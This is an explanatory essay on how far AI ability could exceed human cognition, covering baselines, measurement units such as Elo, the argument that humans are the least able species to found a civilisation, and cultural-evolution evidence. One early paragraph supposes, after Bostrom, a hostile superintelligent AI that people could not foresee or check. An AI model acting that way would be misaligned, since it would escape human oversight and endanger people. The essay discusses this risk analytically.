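# How much room there is for AI above human cognitive ability

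## What it means to have room above human ability

Until the middle of the twentieth century, humans were the best on Earth at nearly all intellectual work. Computers then overtook them at arithmetic, later at chess, and more recently at a growing list of harder tasks. Could machines surpass people by roughly as much as people surpass chimpanzees, or is the best possible performance on the tasks that matter not far above the best human performance?

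Writers on the subject tend to answer three questions at once: whether people are close to the minimum ability that a civilisation requires, whether a much higher maximum exists, and whether the distance between the two affects the danger from advanced AI. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to another. For example, a species might be barely clever enough to found cities and still forecast next month's weather about as well as possible.

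The philosopher Nick Bostrom connects this room to AI risk. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised his argument when his book *Superintelligence* appeared, the survival of many animals now depends more on what people do than on what the animals do, and a machine superintelligence would have the same power over people. If AI can exceed people only slightly in planning, persuasion and engineering, a hostile AI would be a fairly familiar kind of rival, though perhaps a very fast one. A large gap could leave people unable to foresee or check what it does.

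### The vocabulary

Headroom is the gap between human performance on a stated measure and the best performance that feasible resources allow. Someone adding up a restaurant bill by hand takes about a minute and usually gets it right. A phone does the sum almost instantly, so the headroom is very large for speed but very small for accuracy.

Human level means the performance of a stated human baseline, which may be a median adult, the best expert or a large organised group. At a pub quiz, a machine that beat the typical guest might still lose to the national champion or a hall full of specialists.

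A computation is feasible if someone could actually obtain the time, energy, memory and hardware to do it. A courier with 30 parcels can deliver them in about 2.65 × 10^32 different orders. A computer that checked a billion billion orders every second would need more than eight million years to check them all, so this approach is not feasible, even though we know how to do it. Better methods can find the shortest route for 30 stops without checking every order, and much of the argument about headroom depends on how often such methods exist.

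An optimal algorithm is a procedure that provably finds the best answer, or finds it with the least possible work. For example, a person can find a name in a printed directory by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. This takes at most ten looks for a thousand names, and no method that only compares names can guarantee fewer, however intelligent the searcher is.

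A heuristic is a practical strategy that usually finds a good answer with little effort but doesn't guarantee the best one. For example, a courier might always drive to the nearest remaining address. The resulting route is usually acceptable but occasionally much longer than necessary.

Last, a task ceiling is the best score any agent could get on a task, however much it computed. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so an attentive ten-year-old already plays close to the ceiling.

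### Which humans

People suggested that machines might surpass humans before any machine could plausibly do so. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The usual starting point, though, is a 1965 essay by the statistician I. J. Good. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes its definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

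Good's baseline is the cleverest individual, field by field. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from before the turn of the century, kept much the same mark and compared the machine with "the best human brains in practically every field". *Superintelligence* (2014) has a looser wording, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which leaves open which humans one should have in mind. (The book also made popular the idea that people are the dumbest animals able to build a civilisation.)

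*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), published by a Google DeepMind group in June 2026, sets a much higher bar. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large collectives of experts at virtually everything. Its example is a team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools improve people's performance, which keeps raising the human standard, and because without a cut-off the human team could win any contest by first building an ASI and giving it the problem. Above ASI, the paper places a mathematically ideal agent that no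 computer could run.

The amount of headroom depends heavily on whether one measures from a single person or from a large organised group. Above a single person, the headroom includes everything that firms, laboratories and universities already achieve by dividing up the work. A machine could match all of that and still do nothing that humanity cannot do, although it might do it faster and for less money. If the baseline is the group, only abilities beyond those of such institutions count as headroom. People often switch between the two baselines when they make claims about "superhuman" AI.

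People who build tests have to choose which humans to compare AI with, and they choose differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An AI system would be rated by the percentage of that sample it outperforms, separately for each of ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. An earlier scheme of levels, restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), compares systems with skilled adults. A system at the 50th percentile counts as competent, at the 90th as expert and at the 99th as virtuoso, and only a system that outperforms everyone counts as superhuman. Comparing with skilled adults sets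 a higher standard than comparing with all adults. Most adults cannot translate Japanese at all, for example, so a program at the median of those who can is already far above the median adult.

The best expert is probably the hardest baseline to establish. Burnell and colleagues considered a test against the top score in the human sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate. Testing more people can raise the best score but never lower it. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, compares AI systems with human experts on their judgement about research experiments. Its organisers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert score. This is a serious effort by the standards of AI testing, but the resulting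 baseline is still a long way from the best that any living person could do.

Tools also make it harder to compare AI with humans. The experts in *TasteVal* worked with the same AI model that the competing systems used to write code, though they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The human baseline therefore already includes some help from AI. An AI system's score also depends on the software and tools around the model. Burnell and colleagues liken treating the resulting gains as the model's own to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

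### Which measure

The other half of the definition is the measure, which is commonly accuracy, speed, cost or the size of problem that someone can handle. The amount of room above human ability on the same task can depend on which measure is used. A careful person multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand is nearly always right, so there is almost no room to improve on accuracy. With two thousand-digit numbers, the schoolbook method needs a million small products. At one a second, that would take more than eleven days without sleep, and the person would almost certainly make a mistake. A laptop gets the exact answer in well under a second, so the room above human accuracy on the larger problem is nearly total.

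In a line collected on organism.earth, Good gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. Burnell and colleagues separate speed from correctness, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but they want testers to measure it everywhere. A system that books the right flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Ord reports the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, which means measuring capability per unit of input, including training data and computation. By that measure, a program that needs a thousand lifetimes of practice to beat a champion may still be much less intelligent than the champion.

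Suppose that everyone agrees on the task, the baseline and the measure. There remains the problem of the units, and chess shows it well. Chess organisations rate players with a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With d = 0 the formula gives one half. With d = 800 the exponent is −2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99% of the points. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, if one takes "odds" to mean the ratio of the points that the two players score.

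The number 400 is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a course on chess data, the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Elo wanted a player rated one class higher to score about 75% of the game points. FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, calls its scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations, and its lookup table rounds any lead above 735 points to a certain win.

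Now imagine a chess engine that gains 100 Elo points every year on a fixed opponent.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same games show different patterns of improvement depending on the unit. The engine's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds rise exponentially, and its share of the points rises quickly and then levels off. Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, as Ord points out, and papers that report "only" linear improvement in chess programs could as easily have reported exponential improvement. Claims that a machine is ten times better than a person, or that progress is slowing down, therefore depend on the unit, and often no fact makes one unit the right one.

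The formula also only approximates real games. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked it against about 2.1 million games between people rated 2,000 or more. It held up fairly well, but it leaves out the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points. Weaker players did slightly better than the formula predicts, so the 99% above is probably a little generous to the stronger side. In games between engines, the weaker side did worse than predicted.

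Berg's finding about draws is more relevant to headroom. Among engines rated from about 2,900 to 3,500, equally rated pairs drew between 46% and 84% of their games, and the share rose with the rating. Draws limit how far apart two players' ratings can get. If two engines draw 46% of their games and one of them wins all the rest, the Elo formula puts the winner about 210 points ahead. If they draw 84%, winning all the rest puts it only about 56 points ahead. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If it does, ratings near the top must bunch together as engines approach the task ceiling, and a small gain in Elo could reflect a large improvement in play. A human opponent can still be rated many hundreds of points below the engines.

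Ord gives a sharper example of how the choice of units can make a bounded quantity look unbounded. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. If a system does one job an hour and gets 90% of them right, it fails about once every ten hours. At 99% it fails once in a hundred hours, at 99.9% once in a thousand, and if it ever becomes perfect, the mean time between failures is infinite. Over the same period, reliability has risen only from 90% to its maximum of 100%. An infinite mean time between failures is therefore neither strange nor impossible. Ord compares it to the infinity that early equations for black holes gave at the event horizon, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

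Ord calls two measures similar when unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. Elo and odds are similar in this sense, so if a player's odds could rise without limit, their Elo rating could too. Mean time between failures and reliability are not similar, so whether an ability has a maximum can depend on which measure is used.

The same caution applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord regards it as somewhat like a mean time between failures. If the time horizon became infinite, the system would do the kinds of computer work in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long the task. But it might still be worse than a person at learning on the job or coming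 up with something new, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computation.

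## The argument from humans being the first to build a civilisation

One well-known argument that there is a lot of room for AI above human cognitive ability starts from the fact that humans are the only species known to have built a civilisation, and that they did it very recently by the standards of evolution. This argument does not rely on test scores.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that humans fill that niche "because we got there first", not because they are in any sense ideally suited to it.

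The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related point a year earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He grants that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, such as becoming able to share knowledge through language, but doubts that "such a young species as ours is already 99% over a threshold". He finds it easier to believe that people are 10% over, or 0.03%. Bostrom compares people with the least able species that could have started a civilisation, while Yudkowsky considers how much of a new ability people have acquired so far. On either view, people would be near the start of a range that continues well above them.

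### The steps of the argument

The blog post *How intelligent are we?*, by Technically Exists, sets out the full argument. Evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to get from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimpanzees, but only about 5 million years and minor changes to get from there to human brains. That process was unlikely to end just as civilisation began. But farming started only about 12,000 years ago, which left evolution almost no time to go further, so people today should have roughly the minimum ability needed to start a civilisation. It would be an odd coincidence if that minimum were also the most that physics allows.

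With T for the minimum ability and M for the greatest ability that feasible resources allow, the argument runs as follows:

1. Starting a civilisation takes some minimum ability, T.
2. Ability evolves slowly compared with the delay between a species reaching T and starting a civilisation.
3. So the first species to start one is only slightly above T.
4. Nothing ties T to M.
5. So M is probably far above us.

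Suppose a fairground ride admits only children over 120 centimetres, and a child who grows six centimetres a year tries to get on every week. The child will be at most about a millimetre over the limit on the first ride. If the ride closes for two years, the child could be 12 centimetres over the limit when it reopens. In both cases, we can't infer how tall people can grow from the child's height on the first ride.

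The minimum is hard to define. Technically Exists dates civilisation from the first farms, whereas Bostrom wrote of a technological civilisation, which could mean one with cities and metalworking or one with factories and electricity. Farming began many times, but large-scale industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread by imitation, so nobody knows whether other societies would have developed it on their own. It is also unclear whether T describes the average person or the few people who make most inventions.

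T also doesn't have to be a sharp line. A slightly less able species might still have got from farming to industry, but in 100,000 years instead of about 12,000. In that case the true minimum is the ability of some slower species that went a very long time without disasters, and humans could be a fair way above it.

### How far above the minimum

The second premise depends on a simple product:

overshoot = rate of evolution × delay

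Overshoot is how far a species has risen above T. The rate is the gain in average ability per generation, and the delay is the number of generations since the species reached T. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ, is a convenient unit for ability. On most IQ tests it is 15 points, and about two thirds of people score within that distance of the average.

Two possible rates of increase in average cognitive ability are 0.001 and 0.01 standard deviations a generation. The higher rate would result if the people who became parents were on average 0.02 standard deviations (0.3 IQ points) above their whole generation and their children inherited half of that advantage. Even this change would be too small for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

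The delay is more disputed. Farming began about 480 generations ago, counting 25 years to a generation. Anatomically modern humans, whose skeletons look much like ours, appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, or about 12,000 generations. The table shows how far people would have risen by now if they had reached T at the start of each period and improved steadily since.

| People reached T | Generations | Overshoot at 0.001 | Overshoot at 0.01 |
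|---|---|---|---|
| When farming began | 480 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| When modern anatomy appeared | 12,000 | 12 | 120 |

An overshoot of 0.48 standard deviations is about seven IQ points. The average early farmer would then have scored better than about a third of people alive today, and it would be fair to describe people as close to the minimum. At 4.8 standard deviations, fewer than one person in a million today would score as low as the average early farmer. The figures of 12 and 120 are too large to measure on an IQ scale, and no population could plausibly keep up the higher rate for so long. The formula is therefore consistent with anything from a trivial overshoot to an enormous one, unless something else narrows down the rate and the delay.

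Yudkowsky gives one reason to think the rate is low. A new mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s in a population of N takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread to everyone. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, about 1.6 times as many as have passed since farming began. Such a mutation also has only about a 6% chance of surviving its early generations.

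This supports the second premise less than it might appear to. Ability depends on many genes that already vary from person to person, so selection can raise the average by making the helpful versions slightly more common, without a new mutation spreading through the whole population. Yudkowsky also mentions research suggesting that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began, although he expects that much of that change involved traits such as digesting milk and wheat.

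Brain size gives a rough check on the long-run rate. By Yudkowsky's figures, brains in the human line grew about fourfold over five million years, or 200,000 generations. One standard deviation of brain size among people today is about 10%. If each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1, a fourfold increase is about 14.5 standard deviations (1.1^14.5 ≈ 4), or about 0.00007 per generation. This is about a fourteenth of the lower rate in the table. At this pace, the overshoot is 0.03 standard deviations since farming began and 0.9 since modern anatomy appeared. Even if the hundredfold speed-up had applied fully to ability, which seems very unlikely, the gain since the first farms would be about 3.5 standard deviations.

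Brain size is a crude measure of ability. Its correlation with IQ is only about 0.3, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how their brains work rather than from brain size. An average over five million years can also hide short bursts of faster change. The rate could also have been negative for a while, for instance if village life protected people who would have died as foragers. Still, the check makes the larger entries in the table look far-fetched.

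It also suggests a better way to define "near T". If ability rose at an even pace over the five million years from ape-like ancestors to us, then even people who reached T as early as 300,000 years ago would since have covered only 6% of that distance. That is close by the standards of primate evolution, but it may not be close by the standards of an exam or a job interview, where a difference of one standard deviation is large.

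### Why farming began when it did

The delay should start when people became able to farm, which the evidence suggests was long before the first farms. The delay in the argument is short because it only includes the time since the first farms.

People in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East began to grow wheat, barley and lentils about 12,000 years ago. People in central Mexico began to grow corn, beans and squash between about 11,000 and 9,000 years ago. By then the sea had covered the land bridge between Siberia and Alaska, so neither group could have learned from the other. Farming also began independently in China, New Guinea, the Andes and the African Sahel, and probably in ten or more places altogether, most within several thousand years of one another.

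It is much simpler to suppose that the many separate populations that took up farming inherited the ability from common ancestors than that each evolved it late. Late evolution would require the same improvement to appear in all of them at about the same time, after tens of thousands of years in which it had appeared in none. The ancestors of the New Guinea farmers had reached that part of the world by about 50,000 years ago, so the ability is probably at least that old. People had also lived in the Fertile Crescent for 40,000 years or more before anyone farmed there.

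The climate changed everywhere at once. The last ice age ran from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, and for much of that time the weather was cold, dry and erratic. When it ended, growing seasons became long and reliable enough to make farming worthwhile. Several human populations that already had the cognitive ability to farm began soon afterwards.

So the delay is at least 2,000 generations, about four times the figure in the simple version of the argument. At 0.001 standard deviations a generation, the overshoot becomes 2 standard deviations instead of 0.48.

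Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the ice age was short by the standards of evolution. It lasted about 100,000 years, or 2% of the five million years in which brains grew fourfold. It also followed a warm period of roughly 15,000 years, when people with modern anatomy already lived in Africa, and archaeologists have found no sign that any of them farmed. Later people went from the first farms to spacecraft in a slightly shorter warm period, so the earlier people may still have been below T.

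If that is right, people reached T between 115,000 and 50,000 years ago, a delay of 2,000 to 4,600 generations. The overshoot is then about 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations at the long-run pace of brain growth, or 2 to 4.6 at the lower rate in the table. But the earlier people may have lacked something other than ability. There were few of them, and they may not have accumulated enough shared knowledge about plants and tools. In that case, people could have reached T much earlier.

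The timing of farming therefore refutes the claim that evolution had no time to carry people past the minimum. The looser claim, that people are near T relative to the distance between apes and humans, is still probably true.

### From the minimum to the maximum

Even if people are close to T, the argument's last step, that M is far above them, doesn't follow. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why.

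Compare two possibilities. In the first, M is low, only a little above T. In the second, M is high, a long way above it. According to the rule,

P(high | near T) / P(low | near T) = P(high) / P(low) × P(near T | high) / P(near T | low)

The left side is the odds that the maximum, M, is high, given that people are near T. The first ratio on the right is the odds that M is high before we know where people are. The second is how much more likely people are to be near T if M is high than if M is low.

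That last ratio is close to 1. The distance between people and T depends on the rate of evolution and the delay, and a distant maximum has no effect on either. The evidence should therefore barely change someone's estimate of the chance of a high maximum, whether they started at 50% or 20%. If anything, it slightly favours a low maximum. If the maximum is low, people have to be near T, because the maximum itself is near T. If it is high, overshoot might have carried them well past T. If the chance of ending up near T is 100% in the first case and 80% in the second, a starting probability of 50% for a high maximum falls to about 44%.

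The argument does undermine one reason for expecting a ceiling at the human level, which is that evolution has worked on animal brains for more than 500 million years without producing a much cleverer animal. However high M is, the first species to pass T will start a civilisation and look for cleverer animals before any have had time to evolve. Finding none is therefore almost as likely if M is high as if it is low. Suppose an undecided person puts the chance of finding none at 100% if M is low and only 20% if M is high. Finding none would make that person 83% confident that M is low. But the 20% should have been close to 100%, so the person should go back to being undecided.

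Concluding that M is high requires a further assumption. Technically Exists argues that the minimum ability needed for civilisation and the maximum allowed by physics seem unlikely to be nearly the same. This assumption about how the possibilities are spread out is reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable if humans had been the tenth species to build a civilisation.

The chance that M lies close to T also depends on the scale. If M is equally likely to be any number of steps from 1 to 100 above T, the chance that it lies within five steps is about 5%. If the probability is instead spread evenly over the logarithm of the distance, so that 1 to 10 steps is as likely as 10 to 100, the chance is 35%. As with chess ratings, no fact determines which scale is right for ability.

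Yudkowsky argues that it would be a coincidence if making a mind more intelligent suddenly became much harder just beyond the human level, since there is no known reason why it should. Most of his confidence that there is "great visible headroom" comes from other evidence, such as how poorly human brains do at tasks like multiplying three-digit numbers, and would remain if the threshold argument failed.

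He also offers evidence that could in principle show whether the maximum is low or high. If people were close to a limit, the last stages of their evolution should have been slow, with each gain taking longer than the one before. In his example, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. He admits that these are just named points in the fossil record and that nobody knows how much ability each step added. Selection may also have concentrated more and more on brains, which would hide the fact that gains were getting harder. He replies that selection could not have hidden much, because mutations with too small an advantage mostly fail to spread.

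This seems to be modest evidence against a limit immediately above human ability. It is very weak evidence about a limit further up, because ability can rise steadily until shortly before it reaches a limit.

The word "us" also covers people of very different ability. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of about normal size and was, by reputation, one of the cleverest people who ever lived. Whatever M is, it is at least as high as the best human minds, which puts it well above the median adult. Bostrom's sentence is about biological species, so even if people were close to a biological limit, that limit would not have to apply to computers.

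### What it means to be the only one

Yudkowsky takes the fact that only one species has built a civilisation as evidence against diminishing gains from evolving more intelligence. If the gains had diminished, other species should have had time to catch up while the leader struggled with the harder steps. Chimpanzees, for example, might have developed a simple protolanguage in the time our ancestors took to get from protolanguage to full grammar. He contrasts this with poison, since millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest.

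But our ancestors had close competitors. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, lived across Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, and several other human species lived at around the same time. All of them died out as modern humans spread, though how much modern humans caused this is still disputed. Our large lead over the surviving species may therefore be due more to the extinction of these competitors than to the difficulty of improving intelligence. And once one species has a civilisation, it covers the planet in a few thousand years, which gives the others no time to evolve one. So we would expect to find one species far ahead of the rest whether M is high or low.

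Another reading is that high intelligence is hard to evolve. In more than 500 million years of animal life, only one line of descent has led to farms and cities. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and each generation has to find that energy, even when a slightly better brain brings little benefit.

The existence of humans is weak evidence about how difficult intelligence was to evolve, because of an observation-selection effect: someone has to exist to see the evidence, and this distorts it. If only one planet in a trillion ever produced a thinking species, its members would still find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. Our existence is therefore compatible both with intelligence being easy to evolve and with it being almost impossible.

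We may still learn something from the timing of past steps. Yudkowsky draws on work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, and on an earlier result by the economist Robin Hanson, which he explains with lockpickers. In a simple case, many people each have one hour to open a lock. One kind of lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, and the chance of success is the same every minute. About one picker in ten will open the easier lock within the hour, and about one in a hundred will open the harder one. But with either lock, those who succeed will take about half an hour on average, so we can't work out which lock was harder from the successful pickers' times alone.

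If a planet must get through several very unlikely steps to produce intelligent life before it becomes uninhabitable, then on the few planets that succeed, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the available time, however hard each one was. Complex cells and multicellular organisms fit this pattern, since each took something like a billion years to appear. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took only a few million years, which Yudkowsky considers too short for a step of this kind. So if intelligence is very rare in the universe, the difficulty probably lay long before the first apes. This slightly strengthens the case for headroom, because it suggests that human brains were not especially hard for evolution to produce. But it cannot show how hard it would be to go beyond human intelligence, since no species has yet done so.

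A step that is hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times. One is inside ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. Larger wheels hardly ever evolve in animals, because a half-formed wheel is useless and natural selection keeps only what helps at each stage. An engineer can think through the whole design before building anything, and can accept a prototype that doesn't work. Engineers can also run a machine on far more power than an animal could get from food.

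The comparison with evolution doesn't always favour human engineers. The first self-copying molecules may have been one of evolution's very unlikely steps, and Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that engineers had not built a fully self-copying machine.

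## Whether culture or individual brainpower made civilisation possible

The threshold argument is based on the assumption that a species founds a civilisation once its members are clever enough. On a rival account, people built civilisations mainly because language and careful imitation let knowledge accumulate over generations, while each person's ability to work things out alone changed much less.

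Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, so that a group ends up knowing more than any member could discover alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that even dinner forks and paper clips went through a series of earlier, worse designs. Over many generations, many people with fairly weak individual intelligence can produce things that no single genius could have invented.

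If this is right, the first step of the threshold argument is incomplete. There may still be a minimum ability, T, but a species also needs enough members, in close enough contact, for inventions to survive after their inventors die. A species could then be well above T for a very long time before it began farming.

### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution the experimenter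 had just demonstrated.

The children were ahead of the apes only on the social tasks. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
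| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The last row shows that children did better than apes on three physical tasks that required them to judge a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to an improvement in reasoning than to a special talent for culture.

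The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the children were tested by a member of their own species, with a parent beside them, while the apes were tested by a human. This could have lowered the apes' scores, especially on the social tasks. Herrmann's team replied that the children were shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and that an earlier study had found no difference between human and ape demonstrators. On copying, they claimed only that children prefer to follow the exact method they have seen, while apes often prefer their own. The gap between 86% and 10% is therefore partly a difference in habit.

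A more serious problem for the question of headroom is that the physical tasks may be too easy to distinguish between very different minds. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens on a similar set of tests. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their mental development still to come. The experiment is good evidence that children start learning from others unusually early and faithfully, but weak evidence that adult humans reason only slightly better than adult apes.

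### Stranded explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is probably the best-known defender of the cultural account. His lecture *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016), about his book of the same name, uses the story of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and bread made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers began making the bread themselves but didn't follow the whole recipe. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground the flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. Burke and Wills died with full stomachs, while their companion John King asked the Yandruwandha for help and survived.

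Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set off in 1845, failed in the same way on a larger scale. In a magazine article, Holmes (2016) describes how the remaining crew starved near a bay whose Inuit name means "lots of fat".

The explorers had the same kind of brain as the people around them, so knowledge must account for most of the difference. But because their brains were alike, these stories can't show that ability is unimportant. A chimpanzee raised among the Yandruwandha, for example, would not have learned to make nardoo bread.

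Copying a practice faithfully can work better than reasoning about it. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and even amounts too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A cook who drops a preparation step because it seems to make no difference will slowly poison the family.

The same evidence also seems to suggest that there is a lot of room above unaided human reasoning, at least on problems like this one, since healthy adults couldn't work out in several months what any local teenager knew. A better reasoner might have connected the new food with the new symptoms, or at least copied the recipe more carefully, though perhaps the explorers had too little information for any mind to succeed.

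### Skills that isolated groups may lose

Henrich also argues that a group can lose skills when it becomes too small. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, set out a simple model. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, by a typical amount α. Their results also vary, with a spread β, so a lucky or inventive few may do better than the person they copied. The average change in skill per generation is then

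change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Suppose a craft is hard to copy, so that α is six times β. With 1,000 learners, average skill rises by about 1.5β per generation. With 100 learners, it falls by about 0.8β, because the group is too small to produce a learner who matches the old master. Average skill stays level with about 227 learners.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their toolkit had only about 24 items. People on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishing spears with several prongs. Tasmanians had once made bone tools too. Seven thousand years ago, one site had three stone tools for every bone tool. Three thousand years later it had 15, and then the bone tools disappeared. Henrich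 considers innate differences an unlikely explanation, since the two populations had once been one.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes nearly all of this. It argues that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one takes little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If isolation causes people to lose the most difficult skills first, Tasmanians should have lost canoes before bone points. The evidence that they gave up fishing is also disputed, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

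The critics add that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best craftsman. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that this makes skills rise or fall more slowly but doesn't change the break-even population size. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, the whole right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p.

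Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen's team counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and only two found that it mattered. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Henrich's side replies that what matters is how many people share knowledge, which a census doesn't measure. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test.

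Laboratory experiments don't settle the question either. In one that Henrich ran with Michael Muthukrishna, 100 people in chains of ten "generations" learned to reproduce a picture with complicated software. By the tenth generation, everyone who could learn from five predecessors was more skilled than everyone who could learn from only one. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues found almost the opposite with 543 students and paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when each student saw one earlier plane, but fell by 0.23 metres when each saw four.

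So the effect of population size is uncertain, and Tasmania is a poor example of it. The broader claim, that people depend on knowledge they could never have worked out alone, would still hold if population size had no effect.

That claim mainly affects the second step of the threshold argument, which says little time passed between reaching T and starting a civilisation. If knowledge takes a long time to build up, people may have been able to farm long before they did. The archaeological record can't easily rule this out. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* looks at three African forager groups and concludes that many fully modern populations would leave few traces of their modernity. But even a delay of 300,000 years would leave people fairly close to T if ability rose only at the long-run pace of brain growth.

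### Whether the step from ape to human can be repeated

The cultural account is a bigger problem for the last step, the claim that the maximum is far above us. Many people find that claim plausible because humans seem so far ahead of chimpanzees, which can't build computers or go to space. They infer that the range of possible minds is wide and that humans are unlikely to be at the top of it.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay labelled as speculation, considers the possibility that people have an inborn capacity for complex language, which no other animal has, but are otherwise only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. This would fit most of what we observe. But a species can acquire language only once, so the largest part of the gain would not be available a second time. The result might be what the essay calls "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", well above people but not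 beyond their comprehension.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people achieve 1,500 times as much as apes on some measure, with individual ability contributing a factor of 1.5 and language a factor of 1,000. Someone who credits the whole gain to ability will expect another step of the same size in ability to multiply achievement by 1,500. If the essay is right, that step would multiply achievement by only 1.5.

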